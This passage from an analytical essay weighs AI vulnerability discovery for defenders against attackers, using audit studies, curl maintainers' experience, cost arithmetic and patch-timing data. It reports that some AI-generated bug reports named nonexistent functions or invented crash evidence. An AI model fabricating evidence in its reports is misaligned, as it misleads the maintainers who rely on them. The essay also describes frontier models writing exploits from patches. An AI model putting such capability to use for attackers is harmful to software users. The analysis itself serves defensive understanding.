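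Mythos 5.2, the newer model, also did better in Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. It found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Both models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, a problem Carlini and colleagues had noted with earlier tests of this kind.

A security firm that Anthropic did not name compared Mythos with other frontier models and reported that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by every other model. This is good evidence that the strongest model finds bugs that others miss, but at least one competitor found each of the remaining bugs. The figure also leaves out any bugs that competitors found and Mythos missed.

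None of these autumn comparisons includes a small model. AISLE's tests used models from April 2026 or earlier, and the trainer who repeated them already called GPT-OSS-20b ancient by AI standards. Small models have probably improved since, but so has Mythos, and the April tests can't show whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* was published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

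Cryptographers publish their algorithms so that other specialists can attack them, and a widely used algorithm normally faces years of such attacks. In this case, frontier models found weaknesses that many experts had missed in public review, so a lack of reviewers can't explain why the weaknesses went unnoticed. They are in the mathematics, however, whereas the flaws Mythos found in OpenBSD and FreeBSD were programming mistakes. Until the companies name the algorithms, outsiders can't test whether many runs of a weaker model would have found the same weaknesses.

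## Duplicates, shared errors and false alarms from many AI auditors

A defender can buy 200 runs of a small model for the price of one Mythos run. Those runs are worth buying only if their findings differ and somebody can pick out the real flaws among them.

### A hundred runs of one model

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3 model would find a flaw he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how he gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for this type of flaw, and urged it to report nothing rather than something false. He ran the same request 100 times.

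Eight runs found the flaw and 66 reported no flaw. The runs also produced 28 false reports, so only 22% of the reports were right.

Each run starts afresh and the model chooses its words partly at random, so the runs are independent, as the detection formula requires. At 8% per run, nine runs have a slightly better than even chance of finding the flaw, and 28 have a 90% chance. But all the runs have the same p because they use the same model and prompt, so they are more like repeated looks by one reviewer than single looks by many reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the flaw in 100 runs. Its p was probably below 3%, and if it was zero, no number of runs would have found the flaw.

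Even a single AI reviewer can find something new when it reviews the same code again. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the original flaw in only one of 100 runs, but another run reported a similar flaw that he had not known about. Some of the reports also identified a weakness in his proposed fix for the first flaw. There were about 50 wrong reports for each right one.

A majority vote would have discarded the first flaw, since most runs classified the code as sound. When a flaw is hard to find, only one run in a dozen may produce a useful report, and someone has to recognise it among the others.

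### What more runs can and cannot recover

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that turns past repairs into rules, uses the rules to pick out suspicious places in a program, and asks a model about each place. In ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, it picked out the same 8,115 places every time, and the small model gpt-5-mini judged them.

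Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 findings, and together they reported 243 different ones. Only 56 appeared in every scan, and 55 appeared in just one. Five scans recovered 86% of the 243 on average, and Wu and colleagues estimate that repeating the scan indefinitely would bring the total to about 302.

Nobody had confirmed these findings, so more of them does not necessarily mean more real flaws. A better test is the 21 vulnerabilities later disclosed in that version of Pillow. A typical scan found one of them, and the ten scans together found four. Sixteen were not among the 8,115 places, mostly because no rule pointed to them. The model therefore never examined them, and extra scans could not have found them.

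The same study supports small models on price. One gpt-5-mini scan cost about $161 and covered 78% of what the much stronger GPT-5.5 reported for about $900. Ten small scans covered at least 97%. Some of the findings they shared may have been mistakes, but there is little sign here that the stronger model reported many things the weaker one never would. The rules had already done the searching, and the models had only narrow questions to answer.

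Agreement between runs might still help to sort good reports from bad. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, models scanned the same code five times. Of the reports that matched those from Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five scans. Of the other reports, only 14% appeared in all five, and half appeared in just one. Snyk sells the scanner, and some of the other reports may be real flaws that it misses. Even so, a report that recurs seems more likely to be right. This doesn't hold when a model makes the same mistake every time, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a self-consistent error.

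### Different models, overlapping finds

Using several models may uncover flaws that repeated runs of one model miss. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software, running each twice on a real program whose flaws were not yet public. The checked reports contained 265 different vulnerabilities. The most productive combination, which used the model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) in its two runs. Thirty-eight of the 265 were each found by only one model, so dropping a model could have meant missing a real flaw.

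The results of the 48 runs add up to about 3,350 confirmed finds, but only 8% of these were new and the rest were repeats. The share is close to that in Bugcrowd's public programmes during the surge of 2020, when 7% of valid reports were first reports. The flaws also varied greatly in difficulty. If every model had been equally likely to find each flaw, almost none would have been found by only one model.

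Research on other tasks suggests why the overlap is so large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This makes it harder to form a varied crowd from the best models.

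Programming shows the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for the same problems and let the programs vote on the answer. Groups of three or five programs achieved a little over 40% of the reliability gain expected if their failures were independent, compared with less than 30% for groups from a single model. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 AI-written programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, though voting still cut failures considerably. These experiments suggest that mixing models is a partial remedy, but nobody has shown that the same percentages apply to auditing code.

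In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two leading coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both missed a flaw in a Linux kernel file of more than 17,000 lines because neither recognised the kernel's own function for reserving memory for a message. After the researchers gave each agent a list of such functions, Codex found 45 of 50 flaws of this type, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40. Human reviewers improved in much the same way when somebody warned them about a vulnerability they had overlooked.

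Such a list would not help with code that the tools cannot read. Wu and colleagues ran five set-ups, with models from three companies, on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL. Its developers have since published 64 vulnerabilities that were already in that version. The best set-up found 33, and all five together found 43. Four of the 21 that they all missed were in files that none of the tools could parse. However, Anthropic's Mythos programme had disclosed nine of the 64, and the five set-ups together found eight of those. Wu and colleagues counted a find whenever a report named the right function, which is generous, but eight out of nine is still one of the better results for a crowd of weaker searchers against a strong one.

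### Six models and a repaired function

Auditors must also recognize when code has no flaw, because most code is sound. After Fort published his test of small models on the FreeBSD flaw, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six models, three times each.

| Model | Found the flaw in the faulty function | Reported a flaw in the repaired function |
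|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The models' usual argument was that an attacker could bypass the new check by sending a negative length, but in FreeBSD that length can't be negative. Three models were wrong every time, so a vote among repeated runs of any one of them would have given the same wrong answer.

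Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model performs as these six did on average. It flags the faulty function and two thirds of the 999 sound ones, or 666. A maintainer then has 667 alarms to read, and one of them is real. For half the alarms to be real, the model would have to flag only about one sound function in 1,000.

Real false-alarm rates are probably much lower than two in three. Fort tested only one function, which still looks dangerous because its serious flaw was fixed by adding a single line. His prompt also encouraged the models to expect a vulnerability. In the Pillow scans, gpt-5-mini flagged only about 3% of the places it judged, even though the rules had already marked them as suspicious. At that rate, the 1,000 functions would produce about 31 alarms instead of 667. One person could check those in a day or two, but scanning all 7.5 million lines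 of the FreeBSD kernel would produce many more.

GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score also calls for caution, because a model that raised a false alarm half the time would still have a one in eight chance of raising none in three tries.

The various ways to combine runs have very different drawbacks. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty. A model has a 60% chance of finding each flaw and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on each sound function, independently in each run.

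| What reaches the maintainers | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from one run | 6.0 | 500 |
| Anything that at least one of three runs reports | 9.4 | 1,425 |
| Anything that at least two of three report | 6.5 | 72 |
| Only what all three report | 2.2 | 1 |
| Anything that at least one reports, if a test case then reproduces it | 7.5 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the tester can reproduce 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Testing beats voting here because it lets the maintainers keep a flaw that only one run found. Voting also depends on the runs making independent errors. If the model raised the same false alarms on every run, all three voting rules would leave 500 of them. Using different models would work better than rerunning one, since GPT-OSS-120b's answer would have overridden those of the three models that were always wrong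 about the repaired function. But requiring all models to agree would have rejected the OpenBSD flaw, which only one of Fort's eight small models fully identified.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

In September 2025, curl was receiving three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them. A single report could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

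Many of the reports were AI inventions. One report, which Stenberg shows in his October 2026 talk, named a function that does not exist and included a made-up debugging session for a crash that never happened. By early 2026 fewer than one report in twenty was valid, according to the summary of his talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. On 1 February the project stopped paying bounties.

In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the worthless reports had all but stopped. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, while many of the rest described ordinary bugs. Ending the bounty may have driven away people seeking easy money, but better tools probably mattered more, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the GNOME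 desktop, likewise writes in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that most AI reports were poor in 2025 and most are now pretty good, though they ramble, exaggerate severity and occasionally contain invented evidence.

Reports to curl kept rising, from one every 20 hours in April to about ten a day for part of October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of April 18 and October 24, 2026. If each report took four hours to assess, ten a day would require five people working full time.

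Many of the reports were duplicates. In the October talk, Stenberg attributed this to more than one person running the same tools. In April he had noted that the duplicates matched in more detail than human authors could have managed. A duplicate takes up the maintainers' time without repairing anything, but it shows that a flaw is easy to find with common tools. Maintainers should repair such flaws first, because attackers can run those tools too.

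Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change and that the key maintainers were close to their limit. Because curl already has plenty of people searching for flaws, Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. This is risky because skilled attackers can also read the public reports and can combine minor flaws, but Stenberg evidently thinks that a slow private queue is worse.

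### What it costs to check

Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells application security software. An AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, not including fixes.

That is nine cents to produce a finding and $36 to review it. Checking only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as high severity would cost about $36,000. Contrast has an interest in making cheap AI scans look expensive, and a company could reduce the bill by having software discard weak findings first. But the ratio is so large that its exact size hardly matters. At these prices, review costs more than the scan once more than about one finding in 400 reaches a person. If many more do, making the model cheaper would save almost nothing, and running it more often would mostly add to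 the findings waiting for review.

So skilled review is already the scarce resource wherever somebody scans a large program and passes on the results unsorted. GitHub and Microsoft sorted the results first in a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot began with thousands of findings from AI scans. Checking cut these to 99 reports, which went privately to the maintainers of six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, about 95% of the findings never became separate reports.

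AI can do much of this sorting. Wu and colleagues' system tried to confirm 2,125 of its own findings in 14 programs by building and running the software. It rejected 1,099, obtained evidence from a running program for 644, and could not settle the other 382. Only 62 met its strictest standard, a confirmed exploit.

Rejected reports are a concern because usually nobody looks at them again. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own reports, then reviewed 1,232 that the models had rejected. More than half, 680, were correct. Some of these repeated a problem that the same model had kept in another report. If each model's findings are counted separately, the models lost 455 real problems in total and kept 3,979. Losing one in ten is tolerable for a defender with a long queue, although the lost problems may include the one that matters most. Depending on the model, between 5.5% and 34.5%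 of the security reports that survived the recheck were still false or impossible to confirm.

AI is weaker at deciding whether a real defect is a security problem. A memory checker can't settle the question for most of curl's flaws. Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, counts 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl so far in 2026, of which a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14. Most of the other 67 would presumably not have set off a memory checker.

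The two judgements differed widely on the 45 reports that Anthropic sent curl in November. By the maintainers' count, 41 described real defects but only five described vulnerabilities. Three of the remaining four were not bugs. The fourth warned of a vulnerability that its own suggested fix would have created, Stenberg says in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, so accepting the patch without review would have made curl less safe.

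A project short of reviewers could save some time by fixing all 41 without arguing over which count as vulnerabilities. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or days, while the fix is usually quick. Users would be just as well protected once they installed the new version, but they would not know how urgently they needed it.

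## What one strong attacker needs and what many defenders must cover

An attacker can succeed with one usable flaw. Defenders who rely on searching have to find every flaw the attacker could find, fix it, and get the fix onto users' machines. A project that removes 90% of its flaws may leave its users no safer from someone who can find the other 10%.

### The last ten flaws

In the earlier example, a program has 100 flaws, ten of which weak searchers can never find. After 10,000 weak attempts, defenders have found practically all of the other 90. A strong attacker now makes one attempt, with an even chance of finding each of the remaining ten. The chance of missing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, so the attacker has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

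Suppose the defenders add four strong passes before the attacker arrives. Each of the ten flaws has a 1/16 chance of surviving all four, and the attacker has an even chance of finding any flaw that survives. The attacker therefore has a 1/32 chance of finding any given flaw, and a chance of 1 − (31/32)¹⁰, or about 0.27, of finding at least one.

The table compares this with other ways to search, assuming a strong pass costs 200 times as much as a weak attempt. That is roughly the ratio of Mythos's price to GPT-OSS-120b's.

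| Defenders' search | Cost, in strong passes | Flaws left on average | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weak | 50 | 10.0 | 99.9% |
| 20,000 weak | 100 | 10.0 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 weak, 1 strong | 51 | 5.0 | 94% |
| 10,000 weak, 4 strong | 54 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 4 strong | 4 | 6.3 | 96% |
| 100 weak, 4 strong | 4.5 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 5 strong | 5 | 3.1 | 79% |
| 10 strong | 10 | 0.1 | 5% |

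Doubling the weak crowd from 10,000 to 20,000 achieves nothing, while a single strong pass halves the number of flaws left. But a hundred weak attempts cost half as much as one strong pass and find practically all of the program's 60 easy flaws, though only about three of its 30 hard ones. Those attempts plus four strong passes protect users better than five strong passes alone. On these numbers, a defender should buy some weak searching first and switch to strong auditors once the easy flaws run out.

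All these figures assume that the attacker's attempt is independent of the defenders' passes. A flaw that four strong audits missed is probably harder to find than average, which would make the attacker's chance lower than 27%. It would be lower still if the attacker used the same model as the defenders and tended to miss the same flaws. An attacker with a different method is more dangerous. If the defenders' strong auditor can never find two of the ten flaws, and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one, the attacker will succeed at least 75% of the time, however many passes that auditor makes. The defenders would do better to bring in a different strong auditor than to use the same one again.

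### When both sides search harder

AI makes searching cheaper for attackers as well as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides increase their effort. Let N be the number of vulnerabilities in the defenders' systems, and measure the attacker's effort A and the defenders' effort D by how many vulnerabilities each is expected to find. The expected number of zero-days the attacker gets is

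E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The number of zero-days the attacker gets is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all vulnerabilities that the defenders have missed. Suppose N, the total number of vulnerabilities, is 100 and both sides make the same effort. When each side finds 10, the attacker gets 9 zero-days, because the two sides seldom find the same vulnerability. When each finds 50, the attacker gets 25. After that, the number falls because the defenders miss fewer of the vulnerabilities the attacker finds. The attacker gets 9 zero-days when each side finds 90, and none when each finds all 100.

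Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in a border but a large enough army can defend all of it.

Their formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities, and that the number found grows in proportion to effort until none are left. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, and that correlated discoveries would favour the defenders. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because automated tools may well produce such correlations.

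Diminishing returns make the defenders' task much longer. Suppose each side searches at random among N vulnerabilities and increasingly finds ones it has already found. An effort of x then misses a share e^(−x/N) of the vulnerabilities, and with equal efforts the attacker gets N(1 − e^(−x/N))e^(−x/N) zero-days. With N at 100, the peak is still 25, but the attacker has about 12 left when x is 200 and one when x is 460.

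The defenders' eventual victory also depends on being able to find every vulnerability. In a shorter version for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote that the defender will eventually discover every vulnerability that can be discovered. But a crowd with a shared blind spot will never find the vulnerabilities in it. In the example above, more searching by both sides would still leave a strong attacker with ten zero-days.

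The formula also counts a flaw as gone once a defender finds it. If defenders repair only half of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes A × (1 − 0.5D/N) for efforts up to N. With equal efforts, the attacker's supply of usable flaws then rises to 50 and never falls. Extra searching can therefore keep helping attackers as long as repairs lag far enough behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related objection that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

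### The defenders' advantages

Software makers have the source code and know what their programs are supposed to do. Having the code is becoming less of an advantage. Open-source projects publish theirs, and Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from closed-source programs. The model then found flaws in such browsers and operating systems, including some that gave control of a smartphone. Knowledge of the design is harder to reconstruct. A list of the Linux kernel's own memory functions helped both Codex and Claude Code find more flaws in the kernel, and its developers can write such a list more easily than an outsider can.

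Defenders can also search code before they release it. If they catch a flaw then, they don't have to announce it and users don't have to install a fix, which removes all the delays that help attackers. Fort reports that AISLE's system now checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and curl. This is probably the best use of a cheap crowd, because new code still has its easy flaws. Checking changes doesn't address decades-old flaws in software already in use, although a project could search its old code in the same way.

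More computing power helps large companies more than it helps the volunteers who maintain most open-source software. According to a report by the credit rating agency Moody's, described by Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, high computing costs and restricted access to frontier models currently limit large automated attacks. Moody's analysts expect these barriers to be temporary. But defenders share the results of their searches, since one repair protects every user of the program, while rival attackers normally each pay for their own search.

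Layered defences force an attacker to find several flaws instead of one, and they work best when somebody has already searched each layer well. Suppose an attack has to get through three independent layers, each with its own flaws. If the attacker's chance of finding a way through each layer is 27%, the chance of getting through all three is 2%. But if the chance per layer is 99.9%, as it was after the weak crowd's search, the chance of getting through all three is still 99.7%.

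Layered defences had mixed results against Mythos Preview. The model found many flaws in Linux that an outsider could trigger, but it failed to attack Linux from outside the machine, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the layered defences. Those defences did not stop attacks from an ordinary user's account. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain useful, but defences that merely make an attack tedious to become considerably weaker, because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. The layers can also fail together, as they did on FreeBSD.

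Removing a whole class of flaw is better still, because it also removes the flaws that nobody can find. Memory-safe languages prevent most of the errors in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the telecommunications company Verizon found that three of the five most common weaknesses among flaws known to have been exploited were memory errors of this kind: out-of-bounds reads, heap overflows and uses of memory after its release.

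Memory-safe languages don't prevent every vulnerability. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that runs virtual machines, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. The error was in a section where programmers had switched off the language's checks, which is unavoidable in software that controls hardware. Most of curl's recent vulnerabilities would probably have occurred in a memory-safe language too. A mathematical proof can rule out other kinds of flaw, but only for the code and properties it covers. For example, proving that a program carries out an encryption algorithm correctly would not help if the algorithm itself was weak.

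### The attackers' advantages

Attackers can choose their target. If an attacker has a 27% chance against each of ten products, and any of them would do, the chance of succeeding against at least one is 96%. Attackers can also pick flaws that suit them. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, and 34 of them required neither a login nor any user action (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

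An attacker doesn't have to report flaws, judge their severity, or keep reading findings once one works. False positives still waste an attacker's time, but a tool that discards half of the real flaws along with the false ones may be adequate. A defender still needs to find the discarded flaws, because an attacker could exploit any of them.

Attackers can also run many copies of a strong model. In the example with four strong defensive passes, making four attempts instead of one raises the attacker's chance of success from 27% to 45%. More attempts can't raise it above about 48%, because there is about a 52% chance that the defenders have already found all ten flaws.

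Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug". They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

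Open-source projects are particularly exposed because they usually prepare fixes in public. In May 2026, outsiders noticed the fix for a Linux kernel flaw in the public code, and one of them published the flaw before the agreed secrecy period ended, according to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026).

Even a hint about a flaw may now be enough for an attacker to find an exploit. Willison (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, saw suspicious requests to a website about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. Automated scanners send requests like these to websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. A test quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* is harder to dismiss. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents found the exploit knowing only roughly what the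 flaw was about, so he could have used it well before the public patch was available.

### Days to exploit, weeks to patch

Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit a published flaw range from less than zero to nine months. Google's security consultancy Mandiant estimates an average of −7 days for 2025, so exploitation typically began a week before a patch was available (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The same measure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7 found an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation starting in the first week.

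Published exploit code seems to speed up attacks further. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports research by the security company CrowdStrike on flaws that had public demonstration code. Attackers exploited 91% of them within 48 hours, and one after 35 minutes. The 91% is presumably a share of the flaws that attackers were known to have exploited.

By contrast, Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examines 1,656 flaws in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days. Exploitation was confirmed more than a year after publication for 47% of the flaws, and on or before the day of publication for about 13%.

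These figures differ partly because the sources count differently. The 272 days are probably too long, because CISA started its catalogue only in 2021 and added many old flaws. Catalogues also record when they listed a flaw rather than when attacks began, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation. Rapid7's three days are probably too short as a guide to all flaws, because it counts only flaws newly exploited in a single quarter and can easily miss those that attackers take up years later. A few zero-days that attackers had used for months can bring Mandiant's average well below zero.

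By any of these measures, many companies install patches too late. In Verizon's data on more than 13,000 organisations, the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before. The organisations had fully patched only 26% of the critical flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%. For flaws disclosed in the two years to February 2026, Moody's found a median of 87 days for those known to have been exploited and 107 for the rest. Moody's counts from disclosure, while Verizon seems to count from when a company detects the flaw, which could explain some of the difference.

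Delays can start well before a patch is available. In 2026 the security company Wiz used two AI models to find a flaw in PHP on 19 August. Within two days it confirmed that an attacker could use the flaw to take over websites running Drupal and WordPress, and it reported the flaw on 24 August. According to Willison's (2026) timeline, PHP's developers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released a patch on 21 October, 58 days after the report. Working demonstrations of the attack were circulating the same day.

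A company that installs patches within a day would avoid many of these attacks, including most of those that attackers develop by studying patches. It would still be exposed to zero-days unless defenders had found the flaw first, another layer of defense stopped the attack, or its software had no flaws of that kind.

### Who gains from AI, and when

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, mainly by fixing bugs before new code ships. They accept that attackers could gain first if AI companies release their models carelessly. They cite fuzzers as a precedent. People once feared that these tools would mostly help attackers, but they now help protect open-source software.

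The comparison is reasonable, but far more findings are waiting for repair this time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected defenders access to Mythos, said in May that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. A post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's count at that time, which was 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to open-source projects and 97 known patches, or 6%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its data.

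By November the gap between findings and fixes was wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which 217 were marked as fixed and 1,654 as duplicates. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because VulnCheck also traced 442 published CVE records to Anthropic, and projects usually publish a record when a fix is ready. Even 442 fixes would be little more than 1% of the findings.

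VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. The flaws may have been unimportant, or developers may have repaired them before anyone attacked, which is the programme's purpose.

AISLE is more optimistic about what defenders can do with cheap models. In the 100-flaw example, Fort's case for broad, cheap coverage holds against an attacker with the same weak tools, who would find practically nothing after the defenders' 10,000 weak attempts. Many real attackers rely on published flaws, so prompt repairs alone would stop them. Fort's case fails against a strong attacker, who needs only one of the ten flaws that the cheap models cannot find. Most small models missed the OpenBSD flaw in Fort's own tests, which suggests that such flaws exist, at least for any one model.

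Some people who investigate attacks doubt that AI has changed them much yet. Kutscher does not consider breaches in 2025 to have been the direct result of AI. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Pogorelec that company boards confuse an explosion in AI's discovery of flaws with actual exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked involved AI in an operational role. That figure may be too low, because investigators can easily miss that an attacker used AI beforehand to find a flaw. Still, if many attackers were already finding zero-days with AI, there would probably be more signs of it.

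Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders some time. Moody's cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models, which anyone can run, are four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. Software makers have typically taken 96 to 119 days to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and companies then take a median of 43 to 87 days to install a patch. Adding these medians gives a rough total of four and a half to seven months from report to protection. If a typical flaw were found on the day a frontier model appeared, companies would therefore install the patch at about the time attackers could run a comparable model themselves, and the slower half of repairs would arrive too late.
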